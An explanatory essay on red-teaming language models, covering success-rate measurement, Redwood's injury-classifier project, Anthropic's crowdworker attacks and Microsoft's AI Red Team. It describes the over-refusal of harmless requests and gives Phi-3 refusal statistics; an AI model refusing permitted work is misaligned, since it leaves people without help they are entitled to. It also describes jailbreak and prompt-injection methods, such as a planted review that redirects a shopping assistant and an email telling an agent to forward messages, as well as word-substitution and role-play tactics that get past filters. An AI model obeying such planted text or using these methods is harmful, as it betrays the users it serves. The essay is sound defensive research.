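# Who should red-team language models: specialist auditors, internal staff or universities

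## What adversarial testing is and who does it

Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make an AI model, or a product built on one, fail so that people can study or fix the failure. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They reply to text with text, and many now also take actions, such as sending email or editing files. Developers train them to refuse certain requests and to keep to their users' instructions. Adversarial testers look for inputs that defeat this training.

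The term "red-teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a Prussian tabletop exercise of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security. Few AI researchers knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted a very large public red-teaming exercise, and a US presidential order on AI had mentioned red-teaming eight times, by the count in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

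### What counts as a failure

For a tester, a language model fails when its output or action breaks a rule set by the developer's usage policy, by a company that builds a product on the model, or by the law. People agree about some failures, such as leaking private information, but disagree about others, such as hate speech, where the judgment depends on context and on who is making it. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with contested harms and 19 only with agreed ones.

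Testers need a written rule to tell a failure from an answer that somebody dislikes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a public set of 160 prompts that earlier researchers had labelled harmful. Ten of the prompts concerned political activities. Answering them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and would have broken no rule in two. A refusal can also be a failure. Safety training often makes models refuse legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. Feffer and colleagues cite a model that would not give information on buying a can of Coke.

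An ordinary benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so it measures only how a model does on the questions its designers thought of. An adversary looks for one wording that works and changes it after each refusal, so a model that passes nearly every item on the list can still fail within a few hours. Lists of known attacks have the same weakness. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns in the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 that such lists "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may resist familiar attacks but fail against new ones. In all six testing exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

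### From attempt to fix: an invented case

Suppose an online bookshop trains an assistant never to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. The shop checks it with 200 typical customer questions. The assistant declines the several that ask outright for the murderer's name and answers the rest. Then a tester asks for a book-club quiz on one of the novels, with an answer key, and the assistant names the murderer in the key.

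The tester now has to confirm the failure. She checks the culprit's name against the last chapter, because language models sometimes invent facts and a made-up name would not reveal the ending. She sends the same request twenty more times and gets the right name in six replies. A colleague who had no part in the attack compares those replies with the shop's rule and agrees that they break it.

To fix the failure, the shop writes a batch of quiz requests, pairs each with the reply it wants (a quiz that stops short of the last chapter) and trains the assistant on the pairs. This is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that made it fail, paired with the behaviour wanted. Formally, it means fitting the model to the worst inputs an attacker can find. The training may only have changed how the assistant responds to the word "quiz", so the tester tries held-out attacks, which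 the shop has kept out of the training, such as a request for a crossword or for a letter in the detective's voice. She also asks for a quiz on a cookery book to check for over-refusal. If the crossword reveals the murderer, the shop adds that request to the next batch of training examples. This cycle of attacking, confirming, training and attacking again is called the retraining loop.

The quiz request is a jailbreak, a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, the user is the victim of an attacker who plants an instruction in material the model reads, diverting it from the user's task. For example, a stranger might post a review on the bookshop's site with a line telling any AI assistant to add a boxed set to the basket. When a customer asks her assistant for a summary of the reviews, it adds the boxed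 set to her order. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells the model to forward a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target.

### Success rates, throughput and diversity

The most common measure of an attack is its attack success rate, which may be either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios (each one goal in one setting) in which at least one attempt works. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts on each of ten novels, each novel being one scenario, and ten of the hundred attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario is 100% if one attempt succeeded on every novel, but only 10% if all ten successes came from a single novel.

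Repeated attempts alone can produce a high success rate per scenario. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* is 1% and *K* is 392. Chouldechova and colleagues take the 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers to choose from for each prompt, while its rival had one. When Chouldechova's team sent unaltered prompts to Llama 2, an early open model, fifty times each at a high randomness setting, at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts.

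Real attempts are seldom independent, because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that prompt injections against an Anthropic model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. For Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic reports 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. The testing firm Gray Swan ran both tests but used different attacks, so the drop is only a rough guide to progress. Results also depend on the setting: VentureBeat reported that injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while on a graphical desktop without safeguards 78.6% had succeeded by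 the 200th attempt.

A person or program also has to decide whether each attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, and a judge that assesses 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on one system and mostly successful attacks it missed on the other, the measured success rates can be 60% and 46%.

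Throughput and diversity describe the testers, whereas a success rate describes a set of attacks. Throughput is the number of valid failures found per hour of work or per dollar. Diversity is the number of different kinds of failure, and of attack, that the testers find. A tester paid for each failure could repeat the quiz trick on every detective novel in the shop, which would give high throughput but very little diversity. Feffer and colleagues found this pattern among testers with limited time, some of whom kept returning to one subject because it was an easy way to get harmful output. Crowdworkers and event visitors in the cases they studied had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two developers reported testing for six or seven months before release.

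### Testing, evaluation and audit

A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, whether or not it would normally refuse. In the bookshop, that means finding out whether the assistant can describe the endings at all. Anthropic ran such an evaluation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, to learn whether the model could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. It tested a variant with less training to refuse, which had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 in a voter-suppression scenario. The fully trained model refused the task. The high score makes that refusal important, but only adversarial testing can measure how hard the refusal is to break.

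An auditor checks a developer's safety claims and practices against evidence. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from a group that campaigns for AI legislation, likens auditors to accounting firms that verify safety protocols and legal compliance. Auditors may run attacks of their own, but much of their work is reading and reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes reviewers who re-run a developer's tests, ask whether the tests measure the right thing, and trace the argument from results to conclusion. These reviewers also check whether the developer has treated an absence of evidence as evidence of absence. The bookshop would make this mistake if it called its assistant safe because a thousand attacks had failed, when none of the testers had thought of a quiz. A reviewer who works only from documents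 can catch that mistake but is unlikely to discover the quiz.

Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from older security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited may share less about their system's weak points.

### The dispute over scope

Feffer and colleagues, all at Carnegie Mellon University, studied six cases to learn what companies mean when they say they have red-teamed a model. The cases, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, differed in what the testers attacked, what they were looking for, how long they had and what happened afterwards. Half of the organisers published examples of the harmful output, but none published the full cost. None of the exercises led to a decision to withhold the model. The researchers conclude that red-teaming has no agreed scope, and that offering it as the answer to every risk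 verges on "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

The researchers concede that six public cases are weak evidence of what companies do in private, but the lack of public information is a large part of their complaint. All six cases ended in a release. The developers may have fixed what the testers found, or the findings could never have stopped a release, and the published details are too sparse to tell which. The researchers still want the testing done, and they propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, including who is responsible for the fixes.

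Later work has made progress on measurement but little on scope. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two success rates are comparable only if both estimate the same quantity and the prompts and judge measure it properly. They also allow for testing that aims only to show that a failure exists, which needs no rate. Majumdar and colleagues still found no consensus on scope in 2025. They want to widen the practice so that red teams question a project at seven stages, from the decision to use AI at all to the system's retirement. That might catch mistakes no attack on a finished model would reveal, but it would also make exercises harder to compare.

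In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use collections of adversarial prompts. They also found differences among these practitioners, whose professional backgrounds shaped whether they treated the work as open exploration or as a classification task. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC may provide a common vocabulary in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a red-teaming specification they registered as a project in April 2025. Part 8, which covers text-generating systems, has reached the working-draft stage.

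### Who does the testing

There is also no agreement on who should attack the models. Feffer and colleagues found hired crowdworkers, competition entrants, academic researchers and people who did it for fun. Six kinds of tester now do most organised testing.

| Tester | Who usually pays | Usual access |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The developer | Unreleased versions, internal records and the model's parameters, with safeguards on or off |
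| University group | Public grants and the university, sometimes companies | The public product or its programming interface; parameters only for openly released models |
| Invited expert | The developer, though some work unpaid | An early version through an interface, sometimes without safeguards |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Early versions, by agreement with the developer |
| Specialist firm | The developer or another client | Whatever the contract allows, often a test version |
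| Auditor | The developer under audit | Documents, test results and staff, sometimes the model |

The rows of the table overlap in practice. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings universities, individual researchers and regional experts into the company's programme. Gray Swan built its prompt-injection test with British and American government institutes and with developers. Industry money also goes to testers in most rows. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Even Feffer and colleagues acknowledge support from Amazon and JP Morgan alongside public grants.

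Developers can also reduce the access they give outsiders. Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking filters on, and these filters pass some requests to an older model. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Fable 5.1, the older model answered in 23% of the runs. Evaluators working under these terms learn how well the product people use resists attacks, but they learn less about the new model itself.

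The Frontier Model Forum credits internal teams with deep knowledge of their systems and how they were developed. It says outside assessors bring independent methods, specialised expertise and a fresh perspective, and help most in highly specialised or classified fields where a developer may lack the data or the people. The Forum also advises that outside assessment should complement internal work without replacing it, and that assessors should receive only the minimum information they need. This advice suits the Forum's members, who are themselves developers. Feffer and colleagues argue that the employer's interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team that would recommend it usually has no power to make it happen. They suggest that a mixed team could help if the developer had to disclose what the team recommended and what was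 done about it.

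## Paid testers in 2022: Redwood Research with Surge AI, and Anthropic's crowdworkers

In 2022 two organisations published detailed accounts of paying outsiders to attack language models. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, hired contractors to find weaknesses in a text filter that it hoped would never fail. Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to make a chatbot misbehave in any way they could think of. The models were tiny by present standards, and developers now also train their products against automated attackers, so we can't judge from either project how hard today's models are to break. But both teams recorded a good deal about the testers, including how long they took, how much each produced and whether other people agreed that an attack had worked.

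### Redwood's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The fourth sentence could say anything as long as nobody in the story was physically harmed. An injury stood in for a catastrophe, meaning something a powerful AI system must not do even once. Redwood chose injuries because people without special training can usually recognise them.

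The system's generator, trained on an archive of fan fiction, proposed the next sentence, and a much smaller model, the classifier, scored how likely that sentence was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and the generator proposed another, up to a hundred times. The system failed when the classifier let an injury through.

Redwood's written rule for what counted as an injury was broad. The new sentence had to describe harm to a living person or animal at least as serious as a bruise or a cut, or reveal that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Illness and death also counted.

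Contractors first labelled 166,210 story snippets, which Redwood used to train the baseline classifier. The contractors came mainly from Upwork, a freelancing site, and Surge AI, a company that supplies people to label data, though a few answered a post on Facebook. More than a hundred people labelled snippets, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. Redwood then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it on the results of each.

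| Training data | Snippets | Share that labellers called injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Original story snippets | 166,210 | 10% |
| Manual examples | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted rewrites | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first round, contractors wrote a short passage and its ending on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit the passage if the score was below 5% and they believed it described an injury. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrote those passages with new names and details, and Redwood kept the versions that the classifier accepted. Other people then labelled all the examples and found an injury in fewer than half of the manual ones, although every one was supposed to describe an injury. Of the 6,396 manual examples and tool-assisted rewrites in the table, the labellers judged that only about 3,700 described an injury, so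 counting submissions would have overstated the testers' output by about 70%.

In the third round, the contractor used an editing tool that showed a passage already containing an injury and highlighted in yellow the words that mattered most to the classifier's score. The tool found these words by calculating a gradient for each one, which is how far the score would move if the numbers representing that word changed slightly. Clicking a word opened a menu of replacements, with those that would lower the score most at the top. A separate language model suggested the replacements, so that they would more or less fit the sentence. The contractor had to choose changes that fooled the classifier but left the injury in place, and no program could check whether the injury was still there.

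Ziegler and colleagues print one such session. In the starting text, a character expects to search a building with more than a hundred bodies in it, and the classifier's score is 67%. After 23 minutes of substitutions and manual edits, the score has fallen to 0.2% and the prose has become distinctly odd.

### How Surge chose and trained its testers

In its own account of the work, Surge AI says it picked testers from the labellers already on its platform, and that the best had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and the patience to keep attacking the model. It then trained them on Redwood's definition, which raised questions such as whether a hard shove is violent and whether a zombie is a living person. According to a second version of the account on Surge AI's site, the staff had a "fervent debate" about zombies, which did not quite qualify.

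The testers' first tricks, such as euphemisms and double negatives, all failed. Two approaches worked. One was misdirection, in which the story explains what must happen to prevent an injury and then reports only that this did not happen. The other was to describe a wound in poetic language that the classifier did not connect with violence. Once testers found an approach that worked, they could concentrate on it and try variations.

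Surge is describing its own service and gives almost no measurements. It does not report the number of testers, the hours they worked or the failures each one found, so its view of which backgrounds did best is an impression. Ziegler and colleagues combine the results of Surge's contractors with those of the Upwork freelancers, so their paper cannot be used to confirm that impression. They also could not give hourly pay, because they had contracted the labelling to a third party.

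The two accounts are hard to reconcile where they overlap. Surge says it returned "tens of thousands of examples" (in the second version, "thousands and thousands"). Redwood's published data include 9,746 adversarial examples written by people, 6,396 of them used for training and the rest set aside for checking and testing. Surge may also have been counting ordinary labels. Surge also says Redwood's goal was 99.999% reliability at identifying violent text. In Redwood's test on ordinary stories, the finished classifier caught 2,445 of 2,447 injuries, or 99.92%.

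### What retraining changed

To measure the effect, Redwood compared the baseline classifier with three others, each trained on the data from one more round of attacks. Contractors attacked them with the editing tool over 14 days. Each day a contractor worked on one randomly assigned classifier without knowing which it was, and clocked in and out so that Redwood could track the time spent. Other contractors had to confirm each injury. The threshold was about 0.2%, much stricter than the 5% used during training.

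Each successive classifier took longer to fool. The table gives the average time per successful example against the first and the last, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures without the tool come from a smaller experiment that Redwood ran later.

| Method of attack | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the editing tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
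| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Three rounds of attack and retraining roughly doubled the work needed to find a failure. The final classifier also resisted most of the attacks that contractors had written against earlier versions. Attacks written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and were not introduced by retraining.

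On ordinary stories, retraining made no measurable difference. Contractors labelled 100,033 fresh snippets and found 2,447 with injuries. The second of the four classifiers missed three of these, and the other three, including the baseline, missed two each. The sample was too small to rank the classifiers, because the best and worst differed by only one missed snippet.

The baseline did so well mainly because Redwood had set the threshold very low. All four classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which in a chatbot would be severe over-refusal. These rejections did little damage to quality here. When contractors compared filtered with unfiltered endings, they preferred the filtered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many acceptable ways, so the generator could try again. Ziegler accepted this point in his podcast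 interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and expected quality to suffer more on a task with fewer good answers.

The editing tool helped less than Redwood had first thought. Redwood's early estimate was a speed-up of roughly tenfold, which it had not measured rigorously. The later comparison with contractors is usually summarised as a twofold speed-up, but the averages in the table come to about 1.5 times against the baseline and 1.7 times against the final classifier. Redwood still suspected that the tool helped far more with blatant failures, which the comparison did not measure separately.

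### Why Redwood called the result weak

Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In September 2022 he wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted under his username (dmz, 2022), that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Redwood had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced text describing an injury, and it fell well short of that goal.

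One reason was that most of the contractors' examples were borderline failures. In a typical one, a woman who has just killed somebody remarks that her companion made it look easy the day before. The remark implies another death, but a reader could easily miss it. Ziegler did not blame the contractors. Redwood had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way to do that was to make the injury barely visible. A misunderstanding with the vendor also removed the "Unsure" option from the test labels, so labellers had to answer yes or no, and many doubtful passages went into the results as successful attacks.

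Many contractors also found a simple tactic and used it again and again, and Ziegler cited Surge's own description of its tactics as evidence. This was partly because Redwood updated the target model only once while contractors were using the editing tool to gather training data, so a trick that worked once generally kept working. Surge had described a retraining loop that would keep forcing its testers to find new tricks. Ziegler thought this might have happened if Redwood had collected many small batches and retrained after each.

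The measured doubling may overstate the classifier's improvement. Text that people have edited word by word to lower a score tends to look strange, and the classifier may have learned to flag strange text. It would then resist the editing tool better without having learned much more about injuries. The tests could not rule this out, because the contractors attacked every classifier with the same tool or by hand, and the training data already contained both kinds of attack. A quick check after publication showed that the classifier had learned little. With an ordinary cut-off of 50% instead of the very low threshold, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites Redwood had set aside for checking.

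After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, found a blatant failure. Using the rewriting tool, he took about 40 minutes to produce a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier's estimated chance of an injury was 0.10%, below even the strict threshold. The paper already contained a similar example, in which a man's heart explodes, and one of the researchers had taken about an hour to find it.

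Redwood's researchers found worse failures than the contractors did with the same tool, but the two groups had different goals and, according to the paper, used different methods. The researchers looked for the most shocking injury they could get past the classifier, while the contractors were told to aim for a low score. Nobody tried giving the contractors the researchers' goal, so the comparison doesn't show that insiders make better testers. Redwood itself gave more weight to the instructions than to the people in its explanation, and it concluded that a better-run project might still succeed.

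### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic's project was much larger and had a far less precise target. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. They recruited 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. The Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Payments to crowdworkers came to at least $60,000, a small part of the project's full cost.

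Each tester chatted with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The instructions listed some example topics but let testers choose their own, and did not define "harmful". At every turn the assistant gave two replies and the tester picked the worse one. At the end of the conversation the tester rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Testers thought they had succeeded about 35% of the time.

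The assistant ran on one of four types of model. Each type came in versions with 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Testers did not know which model they were attacking.

- The plain model had seen one example conversation, to show it how an assistant behaves.
- The prompted model had seen fourteen examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
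- The rejection-sampling model wrote sixteen replies each time, and a separate scoring model kept the two it judged least harmful.
- The last type had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means that Anthropic had trained it to write replies the scoring model would rate highly.

Anthropic trained the scoring model on the testers' choices between pairs of replies. To collect enough of these choices, it directed 17,739 of the attacks, nearly half the total, at the largest prompted model. This was an early form of the retraining loop, in which Anthropic used attacks on one model to train the scorer, then used the scorer to make two safer models for people to attack.

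The best-known result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while size made no clear difference to the other three types. That result appears when the scoring model rates how harmful the assistant's worst reply was, but in the testers' own ratings, size made no clear difference to any type of model. The scoring model's ratings are also questionable here, because Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to earn high scores from it, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Larger models could have become better at earning those scores without becoming correspondingly harder for people to provoke.

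On both measures, rejection sampling was the most effective defence overall, though the researchers thought it often worked by making the model evasive. The fourteen example conversations gave no clear protection on either measure. This surprised the researchers, because the examples had reduced toxic replies in an earlier test with a fixed list of prompts. They suspected that the fixed list had been too easy.

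### A few testers did most of the work

About 50 of the testers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The researchers also estimated how good each person was at drawing out harmful replies, and found some clearly better than average and others clearly worse. Adjusting for these differences did not change the main comparison between models, but the data set still mostly reflects the habits of those 50 or so people.

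Some of those habits made the attacks less varied. One template asked for an insulting word for a given group beginning with a given letter, and a worker could produce any number of attacks by changing the group and the letter. Ganguli and colleagues blame the way Mechanical Turk pays, since workers there earn more by finishing more tasks, whether or not the attacks are any good. Redwood's contractors had also repeated simple tactics, but they did so because the model rarely changed and the tactics therefore kept working.

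Reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by subject. The most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying or cheating, and bullying. Of these, attempts to get help with non-violent wrongdoing succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Many attacks did not fit any of the prepared categories.

The crowdworkers' attacks also had gaps. The researchers saw none that asked for harmful code, although the models had learned some computer programming. They thought that more specialised testers, or a hint in the instructions, might have led to such attacks. A few Anthropic staff, testing informally, got offensive replies from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. This type of attack was missing from the released data, so the 324 paid crowdworkers had apparently missed it in almost 39,000 attempts. Anthropic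 did not record how long its staff spent or how many attacks they tried, so the finding is evidence that the crowd's coverage was incomplete, but it cannot show that staff are more productive.

### Reviewers disagreed about what had worked

Since a tester's own rating is subjective, Anthropic asked three Upwork reviewers to read each of the 1,000 sampled conversations and judge how successful the attack had been. The team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the reviewers and the original tester together on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the original tester. They called this "poor to fair agreement".

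Redwood's labellers did much better. Two people disagreed on only 0.4% of ordinary snippets, although most of those snippets were obviously harmless and a raw percentage is not comparable with kappa. They disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial examples, even with a written definition of injury. Attackers tend to find the cases that the definition handles worst.

Most researchers have since switched to using programs to judge whether an attack succeeded, but the programs' verdicts still differ. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from two older open models. All eight rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10. Their verdicts differed on the other 112, which included 39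 of the 48 attacks that a human annotator had counted as successful. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge, and two of the judges gave opposite results for which model was easier to break. The human labels came from one person, the paper's first author, so they are a reference point and cannot show which judge was right.

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked for instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug, and the researchers did not know whether the workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. The researchers suggested bringing in outside organisations that specialise in such fields. Later evidence supports their worry about untrained judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed existing harm ratings and found prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording that were rated 100 points apart,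 apparently because people had reacted to how a request sounded.

### Who the testers were

Anthropic also surveyed its testers' demographics, and 115 of the 324 replied. Of these, 94 described themselves as white and 94 as heterosexual, 106 reported no disability, and none was under 25. Women slightly outnumbered men. About two thirds had a college degree, roughly twice the share in the US population. Ganguli and colleagues said that the group might not fully represent the country. They could not say whether its makeup affected the attacks, because the survey was anonymous and they could not match answers to conversations.

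Some evidence suggests that it did, at least for attacks involving prejudice. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red-teaming methods, says more generally that race, gender and region all influence such judgments, and that testing teams often lack variety even when organisers try to recruit widely. In Anthropic's project, the testers' judgments went straight into the scoring model, so a harm that most of them missed would have had little effect on what the safer models learned to avoid.

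Anthropic publicly released the attacks in a collection called HH-RLHF. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list it among the data sets that have made adversarial testing part of how developers build models, and observe that most such collections rely on English prompts. Ganguli and colleagues had warned users that theirs did not cover every possible harm or attack. They also said they had made many of their decisions in isolation, and they wanted the research community to settle questions including "Who should red team and why?"

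## Microsoft's in-house red team

Microsoft founded its own AI Red Team in 2018. Its members can follow a weakness from discovery to repair, whereas the contractors and crowdworkers of 2022 attacked their clients' models but had no part in the fixes. Microsoft (2025) calls the team one of the first in the industry to cover both security risks such as data theft and "responsible AI", the company's term for problems such as biased or hateful output. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads the team, told Microsoft's news site that somebody needs to look at all of a system's risks together before a customer gets it.

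### Choosing what to test

The red team tests the highest-risk systems and works independently of the groups that build them, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. In 2024 the team tested every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and every release of Phi, Microsoft's own family of small models. Product groups also test their own systems before release, using tools and guidance from the central team.

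Microsoft counts the team's work in operations, each of which is one testing project and may cover several products. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. That is an average of about 13 operations a year since 2018, but the pace had risen sharply by 2024, when the team carried out 67. It carried out more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Operations vary in size, and these counts do not show how many failures the testers found.

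Even at that pace, the team tests only a small part of what Microsoft releases. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, about 25 for every operation the team carried out in 2025. The ratio is rough because the two periods overlap by only six months, but most releases must have depended on testing by the people who built them.

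### How the team models a threat

In a January 2025 white paper, the team breaks each possible attack into five parts: the system, the person using or attacking it, the technique, the weakness that lets the technique work, and the harm that follows. An ordinary user with no malicious intent can also cause a failure. The team prefers to start with the harm and work back to the ways someone could cause it, because a tester who starts with a favourite technique may find failures that don't matter to anyone.

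Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars in a user's Microsoft 365 account, shows how the scheme might apply. The attacker could be a stranger who emails the user, and the technique could be a prompt injection in that email. The weakness would be the agent's failure to distinguish the email's contents from the user's instructions, and the harm could be that the agent sends the stranger a confidential file.

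Some weaknesses lie outside the model. In one operation, the team found that an AI video-processing product contained an outdated software component, which an attacker could have used to make the company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Someone who only typed prompts into a chat window would probably have missed it.

The red team gives product groups different things depending on the case. For Copilot Cowork, it worked with the company's reviewers of sensitive uses to list the main risks, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and inaccurate work. The developers then wrote their own tests for those risks and added safeguards. Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" in the tests but gives no success rates. It has also built RAMPART, a tool that,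 according to SecurityBrief US, turns the red team's findings into repeatable tests. A product group can rerun these after each change without waiting for the red team to return.

### The break-fix cycle on Phi-3

The most detailed public account of the team's work with model developers concerns Phi-3, a family of small open models that Microsoft released in 2024. The smallest could run on a phone. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a retraining loop that they call a "break-fix" cycle, with five stages:

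1. The model developers collected examples of safe behaviour.
2. They trained the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones so that it stayed useful.
3. They ran benchmarks on several versions and chose the best candidates for release.
4. The AI Red Team attacked those candidates.
5. The developers used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to decide what the next round of training should address.

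The paper lists 17 members of the AI Red Team as contributors. If they were roughly the whole team, its 67 operations that year averaged about four per person, although several people would normally share an operation.

The testers played two kinds of attacker. A "low-skilled" attacker asked for harmful content, in one message or over five or eight turns. An "intermediate" attacker disguised requests with simple codes, used jailbreaks already online, or began with harmless questions and escalated gradually. Neither was an expert, so the exercise shows little about how well Phi-3 would have resisted a skilled attacker with plenty of time.

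The team automated much of this work with PyRIT, a toolkit it has made public, which generated and disguised prompts and scored the replies. In the low-skilled conversations, OpenAI's GPT-4 played the attacker. The testers checked the automatic scores by hand, corrected them where necessary, and conducted the gradually escalating conversations themselves.

For the new training data, the developers adapted public safety data sets, partly by having GPT-4 rewrite the answers, and wrote their own examples to address specific weaknesses the red team had reported. Some of these examples showed the model a good answer to imitate, while others paired a better answer with a worse one. Haider and colleagues say they repeated the cycle several times, but do not give the number of rounds or how much data they added in each.

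After the last round, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to a set of prompts the red team had used. The improvement may not carry over to new attacks, because the red team's findings had guided the training and Haider and colleagues do not say that they held any of the prompts back from it.

A separate automated test showed a smaller difference, although it compared the Phi-3 models with their predecessor, Phi-2, and not with their own untreated versions. In simulated conversations designed to jailbreak the models, between 10.7% and 12.3% of the samples from the three Phi-3 models contained at least slightly harmful content, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2.

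The developers also checked for over-refusal, using a public set of 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Google's Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Haider and colleagues describe Llama 3 as comparable to Phi-3-medium and slightly better, but Phi-3-medium refused 31 of the 250 harmless requests and Llama 3 refused only six. Llama 3 also refused slightly more of the harmful requests. Phi-3's safety training therefore made it less useful, a problem that a competitor of similar size had largely avoided.

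In August 2024 Microsoft released Phi-3.5, which handled more languages than Phi-3. The red team had tested Phi-3 only in English, so it recruited fluent speakers to attack the larger of the new models by hand in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, with English for comparison. In all four languages, the model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks, but it still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech when testers used role-play over several turns. The team did not test extensively in languages with less training data, and Haider and colleagues warn that safety training in English may transfer less well to those languages.

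### What employees can do that outsiders cannot

The Phi-3 testers tested several versions of the model before any was released, and their findings helped determine what the next version was trained on. Redwood's contractors had mostly attacked a fixed target. Outside testers can also test successive versions if the developer supplies them, but employees can do so without negotiating a contract.

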